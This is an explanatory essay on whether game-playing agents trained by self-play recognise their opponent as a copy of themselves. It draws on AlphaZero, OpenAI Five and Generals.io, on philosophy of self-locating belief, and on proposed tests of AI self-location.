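# Whether an agent trained by self-play knows that its opponent is itself

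## How self-play works and what in it could count as "itself"

Self-play is a machine learning method in which a program gets better at a game by playing against copies or past versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) describes how it has produced players stronger than any human in Go, chess, poker and several video games. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go by playing 21 million games in 34 hours, and a single neural network chose the moves for both sides in every game.

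The question combines several others. A network might learn a great deal about how its opponent plays without representing that the opponent is a copy of itself. It might also represent that and still have no information about being an artificial system that somebody trained. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what a self-play system consists of and what information the network receives during a game.

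### Policy, weights and the training cycle

Self-play is a method in reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and a training procedure adjusts the agent to collect more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. A policy is a rule that takes in the agent's situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A value function gives the total reward to expect from a situation if the agent keeps following a given policy; in a game, this also depends on the opponent's policy. In modern systems, a neural network computes both, using a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one complete game, and an update is a small change to the weights, which the training procedure computes from a batch of recorded positions.

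*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position, θ the weights, p the list of move probabilities, and v an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random weights. On each turn, the program encodes the position from the point of view of the side to move and runs a search of 800 simulations. In each simulation, the network assigns probabilities to moves for both sides and evaluates the position at the end of the line. The search returns a second list of probabilities, π, usually better than p, and the program draws its move from π. It then chooses the other side's reply in the same way, using the same weights but encoding the position from that side's point of view.

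When the game ends, the rules fix the outcome z. Each recorded position now comes with a target for v, namely how the game turned out for the player whose turn it was, and a target for p, namely the probabilities that the search arrived at. The update uses gradient descent, which shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the following error:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes bad forecasts of the result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. AlphaZero went through 700,000 of these updates, each on 4,096 positions, and new games always used the latest weights for both players. Every game provides training data from both sides. If Black wins, the positions from Black's turns are labeled as wins and those from White's turns as losses, and the same weights are trained on both.

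Self-play is much older than this machinery. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, set up a checkers program as two players, Alpha and Beta. Each judged positions with a formula, a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage and mobility. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and three black marks usually led to a drastic change in Alpha's formula.

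When Alpha looked ahead in Samuel's program, it used its own formula to pick moves for both sides, even though its opponent, Beta, was using an older one. AlphaZero's search does the same with its current network, whoever the opponent is. Both programs plan as if the opponent played the way they do, but the designers built in that assumption by hand, so it is not evidence that anything in either program represents the opponent as a copy.

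### Who sits in the other seat

"Copies of itself" can mean several arrangements. Zhang and colleagues fit them into one scheme, in which each policy in training has a rule for drawing its opponents from a population of policies. The simplest rule always draws the current policy. AlphaZero uses this rule, and so does the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. One network with about 15 million weights controls both players and learns from both players' data. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

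Other systems use saved versions of the agent as opponents, as Samuel did with Beta. In AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, the best version so far generated all the training games, and a newly trained version replaced it only after reaching a 55 percent win rate against it, as Silver and colleagues explain. So for stretches of training, the weights being adjusted played neither side of the training games. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, combined the two approaches. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the latest policy played against itself in 80 percent of games and against older policies in the rest. DeepMind went further with its StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, which trained main agents in a league with "exploiters", policies trained specifically to find weaknesses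 in the others.

The choice of training opponent makes some difference to how well a system plays. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, compared three training regimes on a four-player card game under the same limited budget. Each trained agent was tested against three copies of a rule-based opponent, so an agent that played only as well as its opponents would win 25 percent of games. The agent trained with the current policy in all four seats won 43.5 percent. Training against saved checkpoints gave 40.6 percent, and training only against the rule-based opponent used in the test gave 37.8 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gaps could partly be luck. Patwa tentatively suggests that training against old checkpoints wastes time on mistakes the current policy can already beat.

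The choice of opponent also matters for self-recognition. When the opponent is always the current copy, "my opponent runs my weights" is true in every training game, so the network never encounters a case where it is false. Under OpenAI Five's regime it is true in four games out of five, so a network could in principle learn to distinguish the two cases, provided that something in its input reflects the difference.

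### What the input contains

AlphaZero's input for Go is a stack of 17 grids, each with one cell per point of the 19 × 19 board. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more mark the opponent's stones in the same positions, and the last gives the color of the player to move. Chess needs 119 grids because each side has six types of piece and the input also includes castling rights, repetitions and move counts. In both games, Silver and colleagues present the board from the perspective of the player to move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how the program first flips the chess position when Black is to move.

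The input format always uses one group of grids for the pieces of the player to move and another for the opponent's, whatever their colors, which makes it easy for one set of weights to play both sides. No grid records who or what is choosing the opponent's moves. AlphaZero used the same encoding in its 100-game matches against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, and Elmo, its counterpart in shogi (Japanese chess). Since f_θ(s) depends on s alone, identical grids produce identical outputs, whether AlphaZero's own weights, Stockfish or a person chose the opponent's moves.

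One could still infer things about the opponent that the input does not state. Eight successive positions reveal the last seven moves, and the opponent's moves among them give a little information about how it plays. The Generals.io agent receives far more information. Its 38 grids include the enemy army last seen at each cell and the time since that sighting, and two further inputs track the opponent's total army and total land over the last 512 turns. Straka and colleagues added these so that the agent could work out what the opponent was doing behind the fog. The inputs always distinguish the agent's own side from the enemy's, but none identifies who controls the enemy. On the public ladder, the agent received its games through the same input channels as in training, so only the way humans played could have revealed that it was no longer facing copies of itself.

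Some systems do put identity information into the input, but it tells the agent which player it is, not whether its opponent is itself. Where several agents share one network, designers often attach a player label to what each agent observes. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the common form, a row with one number per agent, in which the ith number is 1 for agent i and all the others are 0. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) formalize the technique as "agent indication" in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agent i receives the pair (ω, i) instead of the observation ω alone. No two agents can then receive the same input, so a single policy can do for each agent exactly what a separate policy would. Terry and colleagues use this to prove that one shared policy can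 be optimal for every agent at once. They also remark that in competitive games the arrangement amounts to ordinary self-play.

In OpenAI Five, five replicas with identical weights control the five heroes of a team. Because teammates share their view of the map, the replicas get nearly identical observations, which alone would give them almost no basis for acting differently. An extra input therefore indicates which hero each replica controls.

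The player label gives the agent some information about itself, namely that it is hero three, but about heroes one, two, four and five it contains only that they are somebody else. If a human took over hero four, hero three's label would not change. We can test any input the same way by holding the board fixed, changing who controls the other seat, and seeing whether the input changes. AlphaZero's grids, the Generals.io agent's channels and the player label all stay the same.

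Two players that share weights may still act quite differently if the network receives a label telling it which seat it is playing. The players share the whole rule that maps observation and label to action, so to predict the other, a player would have to apply that rule with the other's label.

### Player, policy and learner

Three things in this machinery could answer to the word "itself": the player, the policy and the learner.

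A player is whatever occupies one seat in one game. It has its own pieces, wins or loses, and exists only until the game ends. Players with the same weights are still separate players. In OpenAI Five, each hero's replica keeps its own hidden state, a running memory of the game so far. In Generals.io, each side sees only its own part of the map and builds its own record of sightings, which the program resets to zero after the game.

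The policy is the rule, stored in the weights, for choosing moves. The same policy can play both sides of a game, and can play thousands of games at once. In some systems the policy consists of more than one network. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego that uses one network to arrange its 40 pieces, another to move them, and a search to refine each decision. AlphaZero also uses both a network and a search to choose its moves. A full copy of either system has to include the search as well as the networks, because the same weights with a different search would choose different moves.

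The learner is the process that changes the weights over many games. It often runs on different hardware from the players. AlphaZero, for example, used 5,000 processors to generate games and 64 others to train the network. The learner also has no side in the game. In Generals.io, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, so the rewards of a decisive self-play game always add up to zero. Training still improves the policy because the update credits each side's actions with that side's own result.

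A player's weights can also change during a game. Berner and colleagues' figures work out to a new version of OpenAI Five's weights roughly every minute, while a training game of typical length, run at about half speed, took around an hour and a half. The machines that computed the moves kept fetching the newest version, so one player could use dozens of sets of weights in a single game.

Whether "the opponent is me" is true depends on what "me" refers to. If it refers to the player in this seat, the sentence is false, because the opponent has different pieces and the opposite interest in the result. It cannot refer to the learner, because the learner is nobody's opponent. The sentence is true only if "me" refers to the policy, and then it means "the opponent runs my policy". Sharing a policy does not imply that the two players would make the same move. During training, AlphaZero draws its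 moves at random from the search's probabilities, after adding some noise, so it may choose different moves in the same position.

An older copy is harder to count as "itself" because it runs a policy that the learner has since changed. The update rule for the Generals.io agent discourages any single step from moving the probability of a chosen action by more than 20 percent, so neighboring versions should play almost alike, while versions thousands of steps apart may have little in common. Even weights from the same moment in the same run can play at different strengths. For the public ladder, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the weights over roughly the last thousand iterations, so the policy that beat the human champions had never generated a training game. After the early phase of training, this average was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version, which under the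 usual Elo formula corresponds to winning about 59 percent of games between them.

So an agent that faces an older copy of itself could correctly believe that the opponent comes from the same training run, but wrongly believe that the opponent would act as the agent itself would in its place. Both beliefs are true when the opponent is the current copy, so an agent trained mostly against its current copy would have had little occasion to distinguish them.

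A network like AlphaZero's might have three kinds of knowledge about its opponent and itself. Knowledge of the policy is knowing how the opponent plays, whoever the opponent is (philosophers call this *de re* knowledge, meaning knowledge about a particular thing however one thinks of it). Recognition is first-person knowledge, the kind a speaker would express with the word "I", that the opponent runs the same policy as oneself. Knowledge of being a trained AI is first-person knowledge that one is an artificial system shaped by training.

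A system knows something, in the functional sense used here, if it carries the information in a form that guides its behavior across a range of situations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* uses "knowledge" in much the same way when it traces how the network comes to represent chess knowledge during training. Whether such a network is conscious is a separate question, and none of the three definitions depends on the answer.

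## Knowing about something and knowing that it is oneself

Self-play gives a network a huge amount of evidence about its own policy. Whether this gives the network any knowledge of itself depends on a distinction that philosophers drew using human examples. A person can know a good deal about someone without realizing that he is that person, and he may behave quite differently once he realizes it.

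### One man taken for two

The logician W. V. Quine noticed that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean either that Ralph thinks there are spies, as most people do, or that he suspects a particular person. Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956) uses a short story to show how strange beliefs about a particular person can be. In the story, Ralph holds opposite beliefs about one man, Bernard J. Ortcutt, without realizing it. He has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he thinks this man is a spy. He also knows vaguely of a gray-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach, and he is sure that this man is not a spy.

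Quine treats a belief such as Ralph's, about whether Ortcutt is a spy, as a relation between a believer, an object and an attribute. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not. Ralph is not contradicting himself, because he never believes of anyone that the person both is and is not a spy. Such beliefs are *de re*, meaning that they concern the man himself, whatever name or description anyone uses for him.

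A game-playing network could be in Ralph's position. Suppose the Generals.io agent expected the enemy's base to be thinly guarded early in the game but rated its own base as safe at that stage. The same policy guards both bases, so the network would have conflicting estimates of one policy, one for the enemy and one for its own side. Training would probably remove the conflict, since the same weights learn from both players' results. But it would do so by correcting each estimate against game outcomes, without the network ever having to compare the two estimates or register that they concern the same policy.

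*De re* belief requires more than a description that happens to fit. Anyone can work out that the shortest spy is a spy without having a suspect. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) also requires some contact with the thing. This is usually a relation of acquaintance, in which the believer's states depend extensively on the other's states, in a way suited to carrying information. One can be acquainted in this sense with a friend, an author one has read, or the unseen driver of the car ahead. Other causal connections are not enough. A stranger may have given someone several colds and caused the traffic jams that made them late for work, yet they still have no beliefs about that stranger. The information may be wrong, as Ralph's is about at least one of his two men.

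A self-play network easily meets this condition. The opponent's moves change the positions that the network receives, and the results of the games change its weights. By the same standard, AlphaZero knew very little about Stockfish, because only the moves on the board connected the two programs. AlphaZero had not trained against Stockfish, and its search used its own weights to forecast Stockfish's replies.

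The network's knowledge of the policy is therefore *de re* knowledge in Lewis's sense. It comes from long causal contact with that particular policy, and the network can have it while treating the policy only as its opponent's.

### The shopper and the man in the mirror

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter, but Perry never caught up. Then he realized that he was the shopper and stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry asks what belief he acquired at that moment, since he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess.

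He would report the new belief as "I am making a mess", and Perry argues that replacing "I" with any other term spoils the explanation of why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry". The same goes for any description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". That description could also be false, for example if he had shaved that morning and forgotten, while "I am making a mess" was still true. Perry therefore calls "I" an essential indexical. An indexical is a word like "I", "here" or "now" whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when.

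A person can have a *de re* belief about himself without knowing that it is about himself. Perry adds mirrors to the store in his example, so that he sees his reflection and takes it for another man in the next aisle. He now believes of a particular man, who is John Perry, that he is making a mess. The belief is true and about himself, and he got it by seeing himself, but it makes him push his cart faster to catch up with the man he thinks he sees.

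A self-play network is in a similar position if it knows how its opponent plays but does not recognize the opponent as itself. It has accurate information about its own policy, gained by watching that policy play, and uses this information to beat the opponent. But the mirror shows one man, whereas a game has two players, who share only a policy.

Perry's own solution distinguishes the state a believer is in from what they believe. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads them to check their carts, but each believes something about a different person. The distinction fits game-playing networks well. If we swap the colors of all the stones on a Go board, including those in the recent positions, and give the turn to the other side, AlphaZero receives the same sixteen grids of stones as before. Only the grid showing the mover's color changes. If the network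 computes that the mover's large group is in danger, it may be in much the same state in both cases, but the endangered group is Black's in one and White's in the other.

### Two gods and two players

Perry's shopper may have lacked some fact about the supermarket, but Lewis describes two gods who know every fact about their world, because each knows exactly which possible world he inhabits. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows everything that either god does, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of the world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are seeing it from. If a god discovered that he was the one on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

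Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does, and either everyone in a world has that property or nobody does. A god who believes that he lives on the tallest mountain ascribes to himself a property that he may have even if the other god lacks it. Lewis calls such belief *de se*, meaning about oneself.

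Another way to express this idea is with centered worlds, which Lewis takes from Quine's discussion of a cat running from a dog. The cat wants to be on a roof and fears the dog's jaws. But a single world may contain one such cat on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so a list of worlds cannot separate what the cat wants from what it fears. A centered world can, because it marks one individual as the center. It is a pair (w, x), where w is a world and x is an individual in it. An ordinary proposition is a set of worlds, so for any given w it admits every pair (w, x) or none, whereas a property can admit (w, x) and exclude (w, y). The gods have narrowed the possibilities down to (w, a) and (w, b), which no proposition can separate.

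The distinction matters for action. Lewis describes an amnesiac who has learned from library books that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford and the other at Harvard's Widener Library. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. Both places are in the same world, so he could learn more facts about that world and still not know which stairs to take. Lewis finds that decision theory needs very little change to handle this. The agent assigns probabilities and values to centered worlds instead of worlds and then reasons as before.

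Suppose a network has to choose the next move in a game of Generals.io between two players, Red and Blue. Its input contains the full record of the game so far, including everything each side has seen, and the complete weights of both players. The two sets of weights are identical, so the input shows that Red and Blue run the same policy. What does the network still lack?

Like Lewis's gods, the network may not know which side it is on. The record fits both (g, Red) and (g, Blue), where g is the game, and a good move for Red may be useless for Blue. In practice, the network could work out its side the way Lewis thinks a reader lost in a library can work out who he is. The reader sees particular shelves in front of him, and if the books establish that only one person is in front of such shelves, he can conclude that he is that person. Similarly, if the network also received its usual view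 of the map, it could compare that view with what Red and Blue have each seen. But the comparison would reveal its side only if the network treated the view as its own, and not just as a third set of grids in the record.

Recognition requires less than this. Red has the property "my opponent runs my policy" if Blue runs Red's policy, and in that case Blue has it too. The property holds at both centers or at neither, so a player that had read the two lists of weights could be sure it had the property without knowing whether it was Red or Blue. A player with the gods' kind of ignorance could therefore still recognize that its opponent runs its policy, though it would choose moves very badly.

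The player does need to know that it is one of the two players. The same network could be used the next day to analyze the same record, and then neither Red nor Blue would be its opponent. A network that could read the lists of weights would learn which numbers the two players use, but it would still have to discover that those numbers were producing its own output. Lewis compares this missing knowledge to the dot on a public map that marks where the map is. A portable map has no such dot, but it is still accurate.

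In mixed training regimes, the difference between worlds and centers affects the probability a player should assign to facing a copy. Out of 100 OpenAI Five training games, the latest policy plays both sides in 80 and one side, against an older version, in 20, for a total of 180 sides. On 160 of those, the opponent is a copy. If a player knew these figures, knew that it was running the latest policy, and considered itself equally likely to be on any of the 180 sides, it should put the chance of facing a copy at about 89 percent, although only 80 percent of the games are between copies.

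### Whether the first person is special

Some philosophers think that Perry and Lewis mistook an old puzzle, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, for a new one. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus, but a rational person can believe that Hesperus is a planet and doubt that Phosphorus is. Ralph's confusion about Ortcutt is similar. Cappelen and Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that the famous first-person cases are further examples of Frege's puzzle.

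Cappelen and Dever retell Perry's supermarket story with Superman. A shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him he is making a mess, keeps passing Superman, and finally realizes that they are the same man and tells Superman to clean up. As in Perry's story, a new belief changes what the shopper does, and the explanation fails if the belief is stated using a different name for the same man, but here the belief is not about the shopper. Cappelen and Dever treat the case of the two gods similarly. The manna-throwing god knows that the god on the tallest mountain is on the tallest mountain but not that *he* is, just as someone may know that Hesperus is a planet without knowing that Phosphorus is.

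They also deny that acting requires thoughts about oneself. On their account, every agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. An intention leads to behavior when its content matches an item in the inventory, and the agent does not have to think of the action as its own. For example, someone using a fax machine has to represent where the buttons are, but does not have to represent himself.

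AlphaZero fits this account fairly well. Its inventory is the list of legal moves, the program plays whichever move it draws, and nothing in the output has to represent who is moving. But Kapitan, reviewing *The Inessential Indexical* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises two objections that also apply to the program. The first is that people find the buttons by their direction and distance from themselves, so a point of view enters even without any thought about oneself. The second is that people deliberate between several options that are all in the inventory, so a match with the inventory cannot explain their choice. AlphaZero's search also compares moves that are all legal, by estimating how the game will turn out for the side to move. In that sense, its grids and estimates give it a point of view, but Kapitan holds that having a point of view does not bring first-person thoughts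 with it.

In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan defends the special status of the first person but concedes much of the sceptics' case. He agrees that the shopper looks like a Frege puzzle. He is more hesitant about the gods, since a version without the first person is harder to construct, but he doubts that they show a distinctive problem either. He argues from another of Perry's examples, in which two people are walking in the woods when a bear starts chasing one of them. They agree about everything: which of them the bear is chasing, that he will be mauled unless he curls up and plays dead, and that this would be terrible. Yet the one being chased curls up, while his companion shouts for help.

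Ninan shows that the example conflicts with two plausible principles. One is that people who agree about how things are, and about how they want them to be, believe and desire the same things. The other is that people who believe and desire the same things will, other things being equal, act in the same way. Together the principles imply that the companion will curl up too, which is absurd. Ordinary identity puzzles do not seem to produce this result. If two people agree that Mark Twain's grave is in Elmira and both want to visit it, they will both look for ways to get there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) similarly distinguishes between arguments from ignorance, such as the two gods, and arguments from difference, such as the bear case, where nobody is ignorant of anything.

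Cappelen and Dever reply that other things are not equal, because the two walkers have different actions available. Only the man being chased can perform the action *that he curls up*. Ninan answers that there is also the plain action of curling up, which anyone can do, and that the companion has the same beliefs and desires but does not do it. This seems right, since an account of action on which no two people could ever do the same thing would be hard to take seriously. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally meant.

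Designers of multi-agent systems have encountered the bear problem in practice. If an enemy attacks hero three of an OpenAI Five team, hero three should retreat and the other four should come to help. Without player labels, five replicas with the same input would all be equally likely to retreat. Terry and colleagues use a pair (ω, i) of observation and player label, which has the same form as a centered world, with a description of the situation and a mark for one individual in it.

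The input i is only a number. A spectator's network could receive the same pair, with "3" telling it which hero to watch, without controlling anybody. Here "3" works like the word "I" because the network's output goes to hero three. This suggests that the first person, in such systems, consists in how information connects to action, whatever one decides about its content. That is enough for Ninan's argument, which rests on the different effects that the walkers' beliefs have on what they do.

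On the sceptics' view, recognition in self-play is an ordinary identity belief. The network has information about the policy that moves the enemy's pieces and the policy that moves its own, and it discovers that they are the same policy, as the shopper discovers that Clark Kent is Superman. On Ninan's view, recognition also has a first-person part, which no amount of information about Red and Blue could supply. Most importantly here, both sides agree that an agent can know its own policy thoroughly under one guise and still fail to recognize it.

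The difference is smaller for a game player than for Lewis's gods. A network choosing a move already has information that bears directly on its own actions, such as which pieces it can move. If it can represent policies at all, it could get from there to the notion of "the policy that moves these pieces". The remaining step is to form an ordinary identity belief, that this policy is also the one moving the other pieces. Recognition thus has a first-person element, which the network gets easily from being a player, but it also requires discovering that the two policies are the same, which is harder.

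### A test based on behavior

An experimenter still needs a way to find out whether a system knows which thing it is. Fluent use of the word "I" is not a good test, because a network that can write learns it from its training text, and a network that plays Go produces no words. In *Self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, Kokotajlo (2024) proposes a test based on how a system uses its information. He wrote it at OpenAI in 2022, with large language models in mind.

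Kokotajlo separates three abilities. Self-knowledge is knowing facts about the model that one in fact is, for example how its developers trained it. Introspection is having some of that knowledge directly, without inferring it from training data or observation. Self-location is knowing which model one is. (He now prefers to group the three under "situational awareness", which *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024) defines as a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.)

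Kokotajlo tests for self-location by looking for a "bridge" between what a system believes about a named model and what the system does. If a model called M locates itself correctly, it does X when it learns that M should do X to reach its goals, but only stores the fact when it learns that some other model should do X. Its beliefs about what M will observe next should also match its own predictions. Treating "I" and "M" as interchangeable words is not enough. M does not need to know its own name, because it can locate itself by a description, such as "a language model that people with these values are training", if the description fits M and guides what it does.

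One experiment Kokotajlo proposes uses privacy requests. The training text includes an interview in which an engineer at an AI company says that the company's next model will learn from edited data, where a placeholder replaces the personal details of anyone who asked it for privacy. The text also includes forum posts by people who made such requests. The experimenter then gives the new model a sentence in which one of these people is about to say where he lives. If the model predicts the placeholder, it has apparently applied a fact about the company's new model to its own predictions. As a control, the experiment includes other people who asked every company except this one. A model that predicts the placeholder for them too has learned only to associate privacy requests with placeholders.

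He also tried asking text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, directly. He told it that an encyclopedia passage contained an extra word at a certain place: "Human" if a human was reading the passage, and "LLM" if a language model was training on it. The model inserted both words, in the wrong place. Kokotajlo doubts this shows much, because the instructions were false and the passage was not training text.

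He illustrates the three abilities with three imaginary systems, each of which has two of them and almost entirely lacks the third.

OracleBot predicts text. Its training data includes discussions of language models, including OracleBot, and reports by researchers who examined their internals. It becomes good at predicting what those researchers will find, especially when the model is OracleBot, because its circuits have developed direct connections to the processes being examined. It therefore has self-knowledge and a form of introspection, but it does not know that it is OracleBot. If it is told what OracleBot should do, it can answer questions about the instruction but does not act on it.

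HelperBot books flights and edits documents. Before its developers trained it on such tasks, it already knew a lot about HelperBot and about which behavior earned reward. The strategy "Do what HelperBot should do" was easy to carry out and worked, so training reinforced it. HelperBot correctly identifies itself as HelperBot, but it cannot introspect, because its short and simple tasks never required it to.

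GamerFriend plays video games and chats with the other players. It introspects and locates itself, but it knows hardly anything about what it is, because its developers removed facts about neural networks and language models from its training data. It does not really understand what a computer is, and it thinks "real life" is another game world. Still, if a player mentions that the company now rewards longer conversations, GamerFriend immediately becomes chattier.

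All three systems are fictional, so they show only that the abilities can occur separately in principle. How often they do so in practice, and whether training can turn third-person knowledge into first-person knowledge as it does for HelperBot, are empirical questions. But the examples do clarify the case of game players. A network that perfectly forecasts both sides' moves from the record of a game is like OracleBot if it never connects the forecasts to a policy of its own. GamerFriend helps show how a player might recognize a copy of itself without having any idea that it is an AI.

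### What would count as recognition in a game player

Kokotajlo's test can be applied to games if it looks for a connection between what an agent knows about its own policy and what it knows about its opponent. An agent that recognizes its opponent as itself should use what it learns about how it will play to predict the opponent, and its reason should be that the opponent runs the same policy. It should also apply what it learns about the opponent's policy to itself, for instance by guarding against a weakness it has just seen in the opponent's play.

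AlphaZero's search appears to pass, but it also used its own network to forecast Stockfish's replies. A person who assumes that everybody thinks as he does will predict his twin correctly, but that is no evidence that he recognizes his twin. To be evidence of recognition, the transfer should be strong when the opponent is a current copy, weaker when it is a much older version, and absent when it is an unrelated program that plays equally well. Kokotajlo's control group of people who asked only the other companies for privacy serves the same purpose.

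Shared weights create another false positive. If an experimenter retrains the network to attack earlier, its forecasts of the opponent may also change, because the same weights produce both its actions and its forecasts. That change could be a side effect of the retraining, even if the agent has no information that its opponent is a copy. A sound test therefore keeps the weights fixed and gives the agent new information through its input or memory.

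In such a test, a switch in the agent's input could impose a temporary rule on its policy, such as "no attacks in the first fifty turns", that binds every player running that policy. A separate signal would show whether the opponent is a copy or a stranger. In some games, the agent would receive a rule it never had in training. If it recognizes copies, it will expect a copy to obey the new rule and plan accordingly, perhaps by leaving its base lightly defended for fifty turns, but it will keep its base well defended against a stranger.

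The rule must be new to the agent. If it had come up often in training, the agent could have learned that opponents with the "copy" signal do not attack early when the switch is on. It would then know how a class of opponents behaves, with "copy" as a mere label for that class. An agent that applies a rule to its opponent the first time it meets the rule must be using the more general knowledge that what holds for its own policy holds for this opponent. One success could be luck or a side effect of the rule on the agent's own play, so the result would have to hold for many different kinds of rules.

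An agent can recognize its opponent as a copy of itself without expecting the copy to make the same move it would, because the two may play from different seats. If the rule forbids the first player to attack, an agent moving second should expect the restriction to apply to its opponent but not to itself.

A plain AlphaZero network cannot pass this test because its input has no place for a signal about who the opponent is. The Generals.io agent gets no such signal either, but it does have a record of the enemy's army and land. A test of that agent would have to rely on this record and use opponents of equal strength but different styles.

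## What self-play makes a network learn about its opponent

A network trained by self-play usually has to learn something about how its opponent plays. Its value function forecasts the result of a game, which depends on what both players do. Since both follow the network's own policy, accurate forecasts generally have to reflect that policy's habits, including its mistakes. This leaves open what form the information takes, and a network could forecast results well without a separate representation of an opponent.

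### The value of a trap

*BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) defines the value function for games with several players. V_i^π(s) is the total reward that player i can expect from state s if each player follows its policy in π, the list of all the players' policies. In self-play against the current copy, all the policies in the list are the same.

AlphaZero's network learns to forecast the expected result from a position when its own policy plays both sides, without receiving any description of that policy. If a position occurs in many games, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is the average result of those games. The network's own policy played both sides of them, so the average estimates that expected result.

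Suppose that a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and that a player can choose between a safe line worth 0.5 and a trap. The trap wins if the opponent errs and loses otherwise. If the opponent errs with probability e, a forecast v for the trap has an average squared error of

e(1 − v)² + (1 − e)v²

which is smallest when v = e. The value of the trap is therefore the copy's error rate.

Early in training, the copy might fall for the trap 60 percent of the time. The trap is then worth 0.6, more than the safe line, so the network learns to set it. But the network also trains on the opponent's side of the same games, where the wrong reply loses and the right one wins. It gradually learns the right reply, and the error rate drops. Once the copy errs only 10 percent of the time, the trap is worth 0.1 and the network learns to avoid it.

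Only the copy's play has changed between these two stages. The stored number tracks the copy's habits and guides the network's choice of move. But a network trained against a stranger with the same error rate would have learned the same number, so the number contains no information about whether the opponent is a copy.

The value function stores the combined effect of both players' habits, and in general the opponent's share cannot be recovered from it. When the opponent falls into a trap, the player still has to take advantage of the mistake to win. A value of 0.6 could therefore mean that the opponent errs 60 percent of the time and the player always punishes the error, or that the opponent errs 80 percent of the time and the player then wins three times out of four.

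### Strategies that are safe against anyone

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent can play well without knowing anything about its opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least a certain average result against any opponent. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes solving a game in similar terms, as finding a strategy that secures the best possible outcome however the opponent plays. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. If real self-play did the same, one could object that the finished policy describes good play in general and not any particular opponent.

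Rock-paper-scissors shows that this objection is partly right. A player who throws each shape a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone, and this strategy contains no information about the opponent. But the value of each throw depends on how the opponent plays. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, every throw is worth 0 against a copy that plays the same way. Against a copy that threw rock half the time and the other two shapes a quarter of the time each, paper would be worth 0.25 and scissors −0.25. So a network that correctly values every throw at 0 has information about the copy, although it could break even without it.

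Go and chess are different because both players see the whole board and neither needs to randomize. If the copy played perfectly, it would never fall for the trap, and the trap would be worth 0. But this value also follows from the rules alone. For a perfect player, knowing how the copy plays and knowing the solution of the game would produce the same forecasts, so the value function could not show which of the two the player knew.

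Actual networks are far from that point. A trap value of 0.1 instead of 0 reflects a remaining weakness in the copy, which nobody could work out from the rules. Self-play may also never converge. In rock-paper-scissors, if a policy throws rock too often, its copy learns to throw paper, which makes scissors the better choice, and so on. *GARIP* (2026) tests a training method that uses a running average as a moving reference point for the policy, and finds that it helps in games where plain self-play cycles like this. In a game without cycles, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and a newly trained opponent beat it only 25 percent of the time. While a policy is cycling, accurate values have to follow the copy's current habits because there is no stable solution for them to match.

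The objection therefore shows that good play does not always require knowledge of the opponent, but self-play networks may still have that knowledge, because training fits their forecasts to the copy's actual results whether or not the policy needs those forecasts. The guarantee also applies only to two-player zero-sum games. In a four-player card game, an equilibrium strategy does not give a player the same protection against the other three.

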